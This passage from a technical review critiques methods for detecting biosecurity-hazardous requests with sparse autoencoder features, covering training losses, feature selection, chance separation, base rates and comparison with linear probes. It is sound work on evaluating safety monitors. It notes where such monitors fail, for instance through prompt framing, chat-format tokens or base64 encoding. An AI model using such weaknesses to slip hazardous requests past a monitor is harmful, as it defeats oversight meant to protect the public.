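The paper's main result, the 12.5-point gain in the first row, nearly disappears once the classifier is retrained. It also lacks the control from the physics experiment. Muhamed and colleagues compared against the general SAE without training it further, so some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind. The last two rows are more encouraging for work on hazards. When the general SAE was missing many of the features it needed, training on domain text restored most of what was lost, even after the classifier was retrained. But gender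 is a common concept with many examples, and none of these experiments involved weapons.

### Giving more weight to the worst errors

Even within domain text, the average loss favours common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the passages that the SAE reconstructs badly:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

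Here each 𝓛ᵢ is the usual SAE loss on one of *N* training examples, and *t* sets the strength of the tilt. If two examples have losses of 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 3, while the tilted loss is 4.33 at *t* = 1 and 4.93 at *t* = 10. As *t* grows, the tilted loss approaches the loss of the worst example.

On a language model with a million parameters, the tilt lowered the largest errors and slightly raised the average error. On Gemma-2b, it increased coverage of rare physics tokens more than ordinary fine-tuning did. It also made the features easier to describe. The labels Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for them predicted more accurately which new passages would activate each feature. Ordinary fine-tuning on physics did not improve the labels' accuracy over the control.

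The drawback is that the features fire more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues say this favours recall over precision, which they think suits the detection of harmful behaviour, but it might not suit biology. A broader feature would miss fewer dangerous requests, but it would probably also fire on more lectures and news reports, and the hazard claim requires the feature to distinguish those from dangerous requests.

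### Contrastive losses

Unlike the methods so far, a contrastive loss uses labels. It adds a penalty when the SAE's codes for texts from different categories are too similar, where a text's code is its list of feature activations. A common measure of similarity is the cosine similarity of the two codes, which is 0 when they share no active features.

An SAE with two features might encode a passage from the forget corpus as (3, 1) and a passage from the retain corpus as (3, 0). The first feature fires equally on both, so it probably tracks biology in general. The cosine similarity between the two codes is 9 / (√10 × 3) = 0.95, so a contrastive term would add a large penalty. If training changes the first code to (1, 3), the similarity drops to 0.32 and most of the penalty disappears. The reconstruction error limits this change, because the first passage is still about biology and the SAE has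 to reconstruct that part of the activation.

The second feature separates the two corpora. It may respond to danger, to a few viruses, or to the phrasing of a methods section, and the penalty would be the same in each case. So a contrastive loss strengthens whatever difference between the categories is easiest to encode.

Some contrastive losses work on pairs. They compare two texts of the same category with texts of other categories, and the loss is low if the matching pair is the more similar one. For one matching pair with similarity *s* and one mismatched pair with similarity *d*, a typical version is

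$$\mathcal{L}_{pair} = -\ln\frac{e^{s/\tau}}{e^{s/\tau} + e^{d/\tau}}$$

where τ is a small constant, say 0.1. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the matching pair stays at 0.9 and the other falls to 0.1, the loss is about 0.0003. A value near zero normally means that the SAE has separated the categories on the texts it trained on.

### Adding a classifier to the loss

Another way to use labels is to train a small classifier together with the SAE. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, fine-tune an existing SAE with this loss:

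$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_0 + \beta \cdot \mathrm{BCE}\left(\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b),\, y\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the number of active features in the code **z**. In the third, the classifier converts a weighted sum of the feature activations into a probability that the text belongs to the category. BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalizes wrong or uncertain predictions. For a toxic text, the penalty is 0.51 at a predicted probability of 0.6 and 0.11 at 0.9. Training can lower this penalty by changing the classifier's weights or the features themselves, and β sets how much the penalty counts relative to reconstruction error.

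Malandri and colleagues tested the method on toxicity and sentiment, with 100,000 training texts for each. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For toxicity, AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.867 at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and from 0.830 to 0.916 at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used texts the SAE had not trained on and fitted a new classifier to the finished features, so the gain reflects a change in the SAE.

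Those starting figures come from SAEs that had never trained on the toxicity data, so a comparison with them combines the effect of the labels with the effect of the text. Malandri and colleagues also released 16 SAEs fine-tuned on the same texts with β set to zero, and a comparison with these would isolate the effect of the labels. The training and test texts both came from ToxiGen, so any quirk that distinguishes its toxic half from its harmless half would help in both training and testing.

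The classifier can draw on many features, so a better AUROC doesn't mean that a single feature now represents toxicity. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025), which introduced an earlier guided SAE, proposes a separate score for how cleanly a feature represents a single concept.

### The three SAEs in BioRefusalAudit

*BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw's weekend project on refusals, gives the most detailed account of training with a contrastive term for biosecurity. Hackathon judges have reviewed it, but no journal has. DeLeeuw trained three TopK SAEs, each with *k* = 32 and 6,144 features, using a laptop GPU and a cloud GPU.

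| | WMDP SAE | Pairwise SAE | Gemma 4 SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Gemma 2 2B-IT, layer 12 | Gemma 2 2B-IT, layer 12 | Gemma 4 E2B-IT, layer 17 |
| Training text | About 222 samples from WMDP's biology forget corpus, plus its retain corpus | The WMDP corpora, plus all 75 evaluation prompts | About 5,000 documents from the biology retain corpus, plus 22 evaluation prompts |
| Steps | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
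| Contrastive term | Cosine similarity between tiers | Comparison of pairs | Included with a weight of 0.1 |
| Reported outcome | Term at 0.060 at the end; tier separation held | Term near zero; tier separation lost | Term collapsed between steps 1,000 and 1,500; not validated as a hazard detector |

The training sets are tiny. The 222 samples are less than 1% of the 24,453 documents in the biology forget corpus. DeLeeuw describes the two Gemma 2 SAEs as fine-tuned but doesn't name a starting SAE. The public SAE used elsewhere in the project has a different design and about 16,000 features. If the two Gemma 2 SAEs were trained from scratch, they had very little text to learn about the domain from.

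Good reconstruction does not guarantee good features. The pairwise SAE's reconstruction loss fell from 2.65 to 0.004, which DeLeeuw calls excellent, but its biology features did not separate the tiers. DeLeeuw recommends the WMDP SAE instead.

The Gemma 4 SAE was trained with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{recon} + 0.04\,\mathcal{L}_{sparsity} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{contrastive}$$

DeLeeuw attributes the collapse of its contrastive term to a hazard corpus of only 22 prompts, but its description of the training data labels those prompts "tier-1/2". In the project's public material, tiers 1 and 2 contain the less sensitive prompts, and tier 3 requires an access agreement. If the 22 prompts came from the lower tiers, the SAE was not trained on any text from tier 3, the hazard-adjacent tier. But tier 3 contains exactly 22 prompts, so the label may be a mistake.

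Whichever prompts they were, the comparison was between thousands of research papers and 22 short instructions. A feature for short instructions would separate the two groups perfectly.

DeLeeuw's accounts of the contrastive term also don't fully agree. In the limitations section, DeLeeuw refers to a single domain-specific SAE and writes that its training "barely moved the contrastive loss". That doesn't match the pairwise SAE, whose term dropped to near zero, and it is hard to reconcile with the collapse in the Gemma 4 SAE. It could describe the WMDP SAE, whose term "held" at 0.060. If so, the separation in the WMDP SAE may have been there from the start, and the contrastive term may have contributed nothing.

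The near-zero value for the pairwise SAE is also puzzling because, in the usual form of a pairwise loss, it would mean that the SAE had separated its training texts almost perfectly, yet DeLeeuw reports it together with a loss of separation. The SAE may have memorised the training pairs through features unrelated to biology, or many batches may have had no mismatched pairs to compare, but we can't tell from the published description.

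These problems don't affect the project's main results for Gemma 2, which rely on a public general-purpose SAE from Google. However, the main internal result for Gemma 4, a gap between the model's refusals and its other answers, depends on the third SAE.

### Does separation count as evidence after training for it?

If the loss contains a term that rewards separation, separation on a small training set seems worthless as evidence. Suppose we represent each of DeLeeuw's 75 prompts by one average activation vector of 2,304 numbers, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. Unless the vectors are linearly dependent, some direction gives exactly 1 for every prompt in a chosen group and exactly 0 for all the others, because there are only 75 equations and 2,304 numbers to adjust. This is true for any grouping, so a feature that perfectly separated the hazard labels would exist even if the labels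 were assigned by coin toss.

An SAE must also reconstruct the activations, so it can't freely use every direction that separates the labeled texts. One could measure how much this restricts it by training a second SAE on the same texts with shuffled labels. If the real labels gave much better separation than the shuffled ones, the separation would reflect something about the model. If an SAE can't separate its own training texts despite being trained to do so, its features are unlikely to do better on new ones.

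The raw training result is worthless on its own. Comparing it with a shuffled control gives it some value, but doesn't replace testing on held-out data. The 75 evaluation prompts can't serve as held-out data for the pairwise SAE, which trained on all of them, or for the Gemma 4 SAE, which trained on 22. They could for the WMDP SAE, whose listed training text doesn't include them. Because they are short prompts rather than papers, success on them would also be harder to explain by the style of the training text.

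### What a sparsity penalty can add to TopK

DeLeeuw's loss for the Gemma 4 SAE also includes a sparsity term, which DeLeeuw doesn't define. Its purpose isn't obvious, because TopK already limits the code to 32 features per token.

If the term counts active features, it is always 32, provided that at least 32 encoder outputs are positive. Multiplied by 0.04, it adds a constant 1.28 to the loss, so it has no effect on training. Similarly, Malandri and colleagues include a count of active features in the *ProbeSAE* loss, but for Llama the TopK rule sets that count, and the L0 is exactly 50 in their results for both toxicity and sentiment.

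If the term adds up the activations, as in an L1 penalty, it makes the 32 features that TopK keeps fire more weakly, which brings back the shrinkage that TopK was meant to remove. Training can also lower the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to match. A feature that fires at 3 with a decoder direction of length 1 contributes the same as one that fires at 0.3 with a decoder direction of length 10, but the second feature's penalty is a tenth as large. Many researchers fix the length of the decoder directions at 1 to prevent this.

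A third kind of penalty applies to how often each feature fires across many texts. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2026) use a loss on activation rates in an SAE for classifying sentences. TopK fixes the average rate over the whole dictionary at about 0.5% (32 of 6,144 features), but a penalty could still change how the firing is distributed, for instance by discouraging a few features from firing on almost everything. That might help with a hazard feature, since a "biology" feature that fires on every training document is of little use for telling those documents apart.

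### Repeating the Gemma 4 result with public SAEs

DeLeeuw trained an SAE for Gemma 4 because Google had not released one; the second version of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* covers Gemma 3. Others soon released Gemma 4 SAEs. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing SAE features, lists several that Decode Research released in May 2026. It also hosts an SAE, dated June, with about 65,000 features for layer 17 of Gemma 4 E2B, the same size and layer DeLeeuw used. Shaw (2026), in *gemma-loupe*, provides SAEs for all 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B, each with 49,152 features and trained on a billion tokens.

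These SAEs come from the base model, while DeLeeuw studied the instruction-trained version, and that mismatch can make an SAE unusable. Tawfeek (2026), in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it*, ran public base-model SAEs on the instruction-trained version of the larger Gemma 4 E4B. At the three layers tested, the explained variance on ordinary text was −1008, −268 and −69, far worse than predicting the mean. Training the SAEs on the instruction-trained model for about 25 million more tokens raised it to between 0.81 and 0.87. This is one person's unreviewed report, but the check is easy to repeat, and anyone using a base-model SAE on E2B-IT should run it first.

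A more direct option is Hugging Face user elrashid's TopK SAE, which has 24,576 features and was trained on layer 17 of the instruction-trained E2B. Running DeLeeuw's 75 prompts through it would show whether the gap between refusals and other answers also appears in an SAE trained without the tier labels. If the gap does appear, the contrastive training was not needed to produce it.

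## What does category separation show?

Researchers use category separation both to find candidate hazard features and to argue that those features represent a hazard. But among thousands of features, some will separate any two small sets of text by chance, and even a real difference may be unrelated to danger.

### Picking candidate features

The simplest method counts how often features fire. For gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues measured the share of tokens that activate each feature in WMDP's biology forget corpus and in WikiText. They dropped every feature that fired on more than a set share of WikiText tokens, such as 1%. They then ranked the rest by how often they fired on the forget corpus and kept the top 10, 20 or 50. Four made-up features show what this rule favours:

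| Made-up feature | Share of forget tokens | Share of WikiText tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "the" | 6% | 6% | Dropped |
| Journal-article style | 12% | 0.3% | Ranked first |
| Biology | 5% | 0.8% | Ranked second |
| Bioweapons | 0.2% | 0.01% | Ranked third |

The bioweapons feature is 20 times as common in the forget corpus as in WikiText, while the biology feature is only about 6 times as common. The bioweapons feature still ranks below the biology feature, because weapons rarely come up even in the forget corpus. In a real dictionary, hundreds of features for ordinary biology could rank above it.

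The 1% limit is also looser than it sounds, because it applies to individual tokens, while a monitor classifies whole requests. If a feature fired independently on 1% of tokens, it would fire at least once in 87% of harmless 200-token texts. Real features tend to fire in clusters, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, also account for how strongly a feature fires. They average each feature's squared activation over the forget corpus and over WikiText, and keep the features in the top 5% by the ratio of the first average to the second. They then choose the 20 of these with the highest average on the forget corpus. The ratio helps a rare feature like the made-up bioweapons one, but the last step favours common features again.

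They also tried to choose features without using any hazardous text. They searched Neuronpedia's published labels for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the top 20 for each. The biology list has labels like "Scientific terms and concepts related to biology". None mentions weapons, toxins or dangerous pathogens, and the closest is about medical research on particular conditions and their microorganisms. The cybersecurity list includes cyber threats and software vulnerabilities, but also data centers, digital citizenship and government positions in national security.

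Muhamed and colleagues present these features as relevant to biosecurity and cybersecurity hazards. Judging by their labels, most represent the general subject, as one would expect from a search for the subject's name. Clamping them still lowered the model's WMDP scores, so a method can do well on a hazard benchmark without any hazard features.

### Cohen's d and AUROC

DeLeeuw chose the features for *BioRefusalAudit* by Cohen's *d*, also called the standardised mean difference:

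$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{hazardous} - \bar{a}_{harmless}}{s}$$

*d* is the difference between the feature's average activations on hazardous and harmless text, divided by *s*, the typical spread within each kind (the pooled standard deviation). Suppose a feature has activations of 4, 5 and 6 on three hazardous texts and 2, 3 and 4 on three harmless ones. The averages are 5 and 3, and the standard deviation within each group is 1, so *d* = (5 − 3) / 1 = 2.

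AUROC is the chance that a random hazardous text scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. It ignores the size of the difference, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the hazardous text has the higher activation in eight of the nine pairs and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 8.5/9 = 0.94. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a *d* of 1.29 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82.

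Both *d* and AUROC can undervalue a narrow feature. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on 5 of 100 hazardous texts and never on 100 harmless ones. It has no false positives, but its AUROC is only 0.525, because 95% of the hazardous-harmless pairs are ties at zero, and its *d* is 0.32. A feature for one rare hazard might look like this, and sorting features by either measure would place it below one that fires somewhat more strongly on biology in general.

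### Separation by chance

Researchers often test a difference by calculating a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature were unrelated to the categories. By convention, they call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05. That works for a single planned test, but testing every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 16,384 tests. Even if no feature were related to hazard, about 0.05 × 16,384 = 819 of them would count as significant.

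With few texts, the best of these chance results can look impressive. DeLeeuw's benign and hazard-adjacent tiers have 23 and 22 prompts. If the 16,384 features were independent random noise, the best one would have a *d* of about 1.3 on these prompts, by a rough calculation. Averaging the 20 best would give a score that separates the tiers almost perfectly, with a *d* above 4, but its expected *d* on new prompts would be zero. Real features are correlated and many would not activate on any of the 45 prompts, so the effect would be smaller, but features chosen this way could still separate the tiers by chance.

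One remedy is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of chance results among the features that pass. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises along the list. With five features and a target rate of 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the *p*-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.7, the first three features pass. If 1,000 features in a large dictionary passed at the same target rate, we would expect at most about 50 to be chance results.

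*VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) applied this method to SAEs for RFdiffusion3, which is a protein-design model, not a language model. It compared 275 hazardous proteins with 275 harmless ones of similar length. Each SAE had 12,288 features, so about 614 would have had a *p*-value below 0.05 by chance. After the correction, about 70 features passed at an early layer and about 340 at a later one, where the best had an AUROC of 0.819.

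This correction accounts for chance, but it doesn't show what the features detect. Yu and Olson excluded proteins with keywords for toxins, virulence or viruses from the harmless set, while the hazardous set included viral proteins. A feature for viral proteins in general could therefore pass. WMDP's biology corpora have the same problem, since the retain corpus omits the forget corpus's topics.

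The correction also does not account for related examples. Proteins from one family resemble each other, so a classifier can succeed on a test protein because it trained on a close relative. When Yu and Olson kept whole families on one side of the split, the AUROC of a classifier using all the SAE features fell from 0.877 to 0.817 at the later layer and from 0.717 to 0.599 at the early one. In text, the related examples are passages from the same paper or prompts written from one template. Treating each token or passage as independent makes *p*-values far too small, and the split between selection and test data should keep whole documents together.

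Using held-out data is the more general way to guard against separation that arises by chance. A researcher can choose features on one set of documents, set the alarm threshold on another, and measure separation on a third. A feature that ranked highest by chance in the first set will usually lose most of its advantage in the third.

Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) acknowledge skipping this step in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*. They used a public SAE with 32,768 features to study Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. They looked for features that were more active on genes for antibiotic resistance, and displayed two that fired more strongly on genes for resistance to one class of antibiotics than on other resistance genes. Because they chose and displayed the features on the same data, they call them "descriptive candidate associations rather than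 independently validated features". The same description fits most hazard features that researchers have found by comparing two sets of text.

### The tier results in BioRefusalAudit

DeLeeuw's main measure, the divergence score *D*, compares a model's response with its internal features. A set of automated judges first describes the response with five weights, **s**, for refusing, complying, partly complying, hedging and evading. The SAE gives five numbers, **f**, for the average activity of features in five groups: biology content, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging and deception. A table of 25 numbers, *T*, converts the description of the response into the feature pattern one would expect to go with it. The score is

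$$D(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{f}) = 1 - \cos\left(\mathbf{f},\, T^{\top}\mathbf{s}\right)$$

*D* is 0 if the actual and expected patterns point the same way, and it rises as they diverge. Because *D* measures a mismatch between response and features, a high value doesn't necessarily mean that hazard features are active.

On Gemma 2 2B-IT with Google's public SAE, *D* averaged 0.467 on the benign prompts and 0.669 on the hazard-adjacent ones, a *d* of 1.29. DeLeeuw had fitted *T* on the same 75 prompts. On prompts with different framing, *d* was −0.967, so the benign prompts scored higher by almost a full standard deviation. If the original result had been pure luck, one would expect a value near zero. The large reversal suggests that *D* responds strongly to how a prompt is framed.

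Many of the original prompts described a category instead of asking a question. DeLeeuw's example begins with the name of its tier, "hazard_adjacent". If the other prompts in that tier also began this way, a feature for that phrase would be enough to separate the tiers.

DeLeeuw then ran 100 ordinary prompts per tier, and the order held, with *D* averaging 0.473 on benign prompts, 0.675 on dual-use and 0.714 on hazard-adjacent. This is better evidence, though DeLeeuw again used the test prompts in fitting *T*. Most of the difference is between benign and dual-use prompts. The step from dual-use to hazard-adjacent is only 0.039, but it matters most for the hazard claim because prompts in those two tiers share a subject. Within the hazard-adjacent tier, changing the framing alone moved the average *D* by 0.035, from 0.698 for obfuscated prompts to 0.733 for educational ones.

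The judges' software mislabelled 29 of the original 75 responses as refusals. DeLeeuw corrected the labels and reports that the *D* values did not change. But *D* depends on how each response is labelled, so correcting 29 labels should have changed at least some values. DeLeeuw most likely didn't recompute *D*, in which case the published tier averages are partly based on faulty labels.

### Counting the flags per response

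*BioRefusalAudit* also flags cases where hazard features are active when the model refuses, and cases where refusal features are active when it complies. On the 300 ordinary prompts, DeLeeuw reports refusals with active hazard features on 5 per 100 benign prompts, 19 per 100 dual-use prompts and 39 per 100 hazard-adjacent prompts. The rate appears to rise steadily with hazard.

However, the model also refused more often in the higher tiers, so there were more refusals in which the flag could appear. Dividing by the number of responses of the relevant type removes this effect. This assumes that each flag appears only on the type of response it is named for, which DeLeeuw notes still needs to be confirmed.

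| Tier | Refusals with hazard features active | Compliances with refusal features active |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 5 of 16 (31%) | 82 of 84 (98%) |
| Dual-use | 19 of 24 (79%) | 76 of 76 (100%) |
| Hazard-adjacent | 39 of 67 (58%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |

The steady rise disappears, and hazard features are active most often in refusals of dual-use prompts. Their higher rate for dual-use than for hazard-adjacent prompts could be chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (about 60% to 91% for dual-use and 46% to 69% for hazard-adjacent). The benign rate seems lower than the dual-use rate, so the features may respond to something in dual-use prompts that benign ones lack, such as vocabulary about pathogens and biosafety. There is no sign that they respond more to hazard-adjacent prompts than to dual-use ones.

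The refusal features were active in nearly every compliant response in every tier. Features that are almost always active carry little information, and calling them active "despite" compliance suggests a conflict that may not exist. To show a conflict, DeLeeuw would need to report how often the same features are active during refusals. If they are active in nearly all refusals too, they may just respond to biology, or the threshold for counting them as active may be too low.

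The project's *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer* (2026) reports a related measure from the original 75 prompts, based on intervening on the refusal features. By this measure, a refusal "circuit" was present on 87% of benign prompts (20 of 23) and 73% of hazard-adjacent ones (16 of 22), and the site concludes that the measure detects biology rather than hazard. The samples are too small to establish that the benign rate is higher, but they also show no sign that the rate rises with hazard.

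### The gap between complying and refusing

*BioRefusalAudit* measured *D* on Gemma 4 E2B-IT, using an SAE that DeLeeuw trained for that model. *D* averaged 0.896 over 59 compliances and 0.249 over 16 refusals, a gap of 0.647, and the two groups didn't overlap. DeLeeuw calls this the cleanest indication that *D* can distinguish compliance from refusal using the model's activations.

But the formula for *D* already includes the type of response, so *D* can separate refusals from compliances even when the features don't change. Suppose a simplified version has two feature groups, refusal and compliance, and the expected pattern is (1, 0) for a refusal and (0, 1) for a compliance. If the features have the values (0.96, 0.28) for every prompt, *D* is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 for every refusal and 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 for every compliance. The gap is 0.68, with no overlap.

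The published spreads fit this explanation. The standard deviation of *D* was 0.001 among the compliances and 0.004 among the refusals, even though the prompts ranged from school biology to dangerous pathogens. If the features varied much with the prompt, *D* would probably vary too. So the features were probably nearly constant, and the gap probably comes from the labels. This is an inference, because DeLeeuw doesn't report the feature values behind the averages. The features might instead have one fixed pattern for refusals and another for compliances, or they might vary without changing *D*.

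Replacing each response's features with the average over all 75 responses and recomputing *D* tests how much the features contribute to the gap. If the gap is still about 0.647, they contributed almost nothing.

The number of refusals is also unexplained. There were 16 here, but in another test the same model refused 65 of the 75 prompts when they used the standard chat format and none when they didn't. A limit of 150 tokens on each answer may be responsible, as the model refused nothing under a limit of 80.

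### Controls

A feature can still separate hazardous from harmless text in new samples because of something other than hazard. Testing for this requires harmless text that matches the hazardous text in every other respect.

Vocabulary is the most important thing to match. Each hazardous text about a pathogen needs harmless comparison texts that use the same terms, such as a vaccine paper or a lecture on the same pathogen. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, is a useful example. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task stays the same and only the biological risk changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use. The paper uses the prompts to study refusals, but researchers could run similar ones through an SAE to check whether a feature's activation rises with the risk in each group.

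Text length affects even measures that seem to adjust for it. Muhamed and colleagues score a text by the fraction of its tokens that activate at least one chosen feature. Suppose each token in harmless text has an independent 10% chance of doing so, and the alarm threshold is 15%. About 13% of harmless 20-token prompts would exceed the threshold by chance, but almost no harmless 2,000-token papers would. Comparing short hazardous prompts with long harmless papers would therefore produce separation from length alone.

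Researchers should also control for format by comparing hazardous requests with harmless requests, not with articles. Gemma 4's change from 65 refusals to none came entirely from the chat-format markers around the prompt, so a few tokens unrelated to the subject can greatly change a model's behaviour.

Guntoro and colleagues trained classifiers on Evo 2's activations using closely matched genes. They paired nearly every resistance gene with a harmless gene from the same genome that had a length within 20% and a similar share of the DNA letters G and C, then tested the classifiers on genomes not used in training. The results still depended heavily on the comparison set, so a single AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which set was used. A classifier for resistance to one family of antibiotics had an AUROC of 0.998 against other resistance genes and 0.963 against the matched harmless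 genes, but only 0.783 against genes that help bacteria cause disease. The last figure is uncertain because that set had just 31 genes.

A hazard feature might also respond to taboo. DeLeeuw tested this idea with psilocybin, a compound in some mushrooms. US federal law prohibits it, but DeLeeuw describes it as biologically non-toxic. Gemma 2 2B-IT refused one of four prompts about growing the mushrooms under an 80-token limit and two under a 150-token limit. It refused none of the 22 hazard-adjacent biology prompts. DeLeeuw suggests that refusals follow legality and cultural salience more than danger.

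There are too few prompts to support this conclusion. With one refusal in four prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The contrast with hazardous biology is also weaker than it seems, because the model hedged on all 22 of those prompts and fully complied with none. Llama 3.2 1B showed the opposite pattern, refusing none of the prompts about psilocybin's cultivation or pharmacology and 91% of the hazard-adjacent ones. Kumar's *BioCalibrate* provides better support. It tested eight models on 169 pairs of queries and found that refusals tracked a pathogen's notoriety more than its practical risk.

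Both studies measured what models did, and DeLeeuw's psilocybin runs did not record feature activations, so it is still an open question whether hazard features respond to taboo. One could test this by running the psilocybin prompts and other alarming but harmless text, such as histories of plague, through the public Gemma 2 SAE.

### Base rates

Even a feature that passes all these controls may raise mostly false alarms in use, because hazardous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hazardous, and a feature fires on 90% of hazardous requests and 2% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would fire on 90 of the 100 hazardous ones and 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 20,088 alarms, or about 0.4%, would be correct.

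Cohen's *d* and AUROC don't show this problem because neither depends on how common hazardous requests are. Test sets also obscure it because they usually contain similar numbers of hazardous and harmless texts. On an evenly divided set, 98% of the same feature's alarms would be correct.

A monitor whose alarms are correct 0.4% of the time can still be useful as a first filter. It sends about 2% of traffic to a slower, more careful check, and hazardous requests are about 45 times as common in that 2% as in all traffic. But the provider couldn't reasonably block or report users based on the alarm alone. For half the alarms to be correct, the feature could fire on no more than about one in 11,000 harmless requests.

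Showing that a feature is this accurate takes a lot of harmless text. DeLeeuw's benign tier has 23 prompts, and a feature that never fires on any of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 12%. Ruling out a rate above one in 11,000 with 95% confidence would require about 33,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

Those requests must also resemble the ones the monitor will process. Muhamed and colleagues set their threshold so that 5% of WikiText passages exceed it, then checked that it separated WMDP's biology questions from questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging. Neither harmless set was chosen to represent ordinary biology. Suppose biology makes up 1% of a provider's traffic, and a feature fires on every biology request and nothing else. It would flag every harmless biology question, yet its false-alarm rate over all traffic would be only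 about 1%.

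## Do the features detect hazard better than simpler methods?

Even if a feature separates hazardous from harmless text on held-out data, a simpler detector may do it better. If counting keywords works just as well, the feature may only be tracking vocabulary. If a linear classifier on the same activations works much better, those activations contain information about hazard that the feature misses.

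### The rival detectors

The simplest alternative counts words from a list or learns a weight for each word from labelled examples. It ignores word order, so it tends to fail to distinguish a lecture from a dangerous request that uses the same terms.

A second simpler method subtracts the model's average activations over harmless texts from its average over hazardous texts, then scores each text by the dot product of its activations with that difference. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, one for biology and one for danger. If dangerous biology requests average (3, 2) and harmless biology texts average (3, 0), the difference is (0, 2), so only danger affects the score. If the harmless texts are instead about everyday subjects and average (0, 0), the difference is (3, 2), so biology raises the score too. The hazardous requests then score 13 on average and the everyday texts score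 0, while a harmless virology lecture at (3, 0) scores 3 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 9. The detector flags the lecture because its score is closer to the hazardous average. Badly matched harmless texts therefore undermine both this method and the selection of features.

A linear probe learns its direction from the labelled examples. In the usual version, logistic regression, the probability that a text is hazardous is

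$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The SAE's encoder uses a similar sum, but the probe's weights come from examples of hazard. We should therefore expect the probe to win on text that resembles its training examples. The hope for SAEs was that they would do better on unfamiliar text, because a probe can pick up any accidental difference between the two groups.

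The last kind of simpler method classifies the text itself, using either a separate classifier or a language model asked whether a request is dangerous. This needs no access to the monitored model's activations, but it usually takes more compute than a probe. It also lacks the privacy advantage that DeLeeuw claims for features, which linear probes share because they too need only activations.

### Pooling

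Features and probes produce a number for each token, but a monitor needs one for the whole text. Combining them is called pooling. If a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 5, 0 and 1, last-token pooling gives 1 and maximum pooling gives 5. Maximum pooling catches a brief mention in the middle of a long prompt, but longer texts are more likely to produce a high value by chance. Last-token pooling works if the model's activations at the last token contain the relevant information from earlier in the text.

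Maximum pooling suits features better than raw activations. If two tokens have the activations (3, −4) and (−1, 2), taking the maximum of each dimension gives (3, 2), which combines values from different tokens and loses the −4. Attention pooling is a fairer method for raw activations. The probe learns one direction to weight the tokens and another to score them. If three tokens have relevance values of 0, 0 and 3 and hazard scores of −1, −1 and 2, softmax gives the third token about 91% of the weight, so the pooled score is 1.73, compared with 0 for a plain average.

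In a fair comparison, the sparse autoencoder features and the simpler methods get the same texts, a suitable layer, equally good pooling and equal tuning, and are then tested on data that wasn't used to make any of those choices.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In a preliminary 2024 study on bioweapons, Bricken and colleagues trained logistic classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using either SAE features or raw activations from the middle of the residual stream. They also added extra biology text to the SAE's training data. They ran the experiment on an 18-layer research model and again on Claude 3 Sonnet, with an SAE of one million features. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several synthetic sets and one set written by people.

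With maximum pooling, features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. On the human-written prompts, raw activations were slightly ahead for Claude 3 Sonnet, and last-token pooling beat maximum pooling. The researchers weren't sure why, but they suggest that maximum pooling may make it easier for the classifier to fit quirks of the synthetic text, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. The human-written set is probably the better guide to real requests, so the raw activations' lead there counts against the features.

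The strongest result for features came from synthetic prompts converted into other languages and into encodings such as base64, which writes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. In one of the researchers' examples, the raw-activation classifier changed its classification of a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia when the question was in text-message spelling, while the feature classifier called both versions harmless.

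This is some evidence that features handle unfamiliar forms of text better. But the converted prompts kept the content of the synthetic ones, so any quirks in the content that survived conversion could still help the classifier.

To check what the SAE had left out, Bricken and colleagues also subtracted its reconstruction from the original activation, trained a classifier on the remainder, and gave that classifier's prediction to the feature classifier as an extra input. Where the feature classifier had performed worse than one trained on raw activations, the extra input closed the gap.

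More surprisingly, the remainder alone did about as well as the features or the raw activations. The researchers suggest that shrinkage may be responsible, but they didn't investigate further. This SAE had an L1 penalty, so part of each feature's contribution may have stayed in the remainder, where another classifier could use it. Repeating the experiment on a TopK or JumpReLU SAE would test this explanation. Either way, good classification from the features doesn't show that the SAE had gathered the hazard information into them, because much of it was still available in the remainder.

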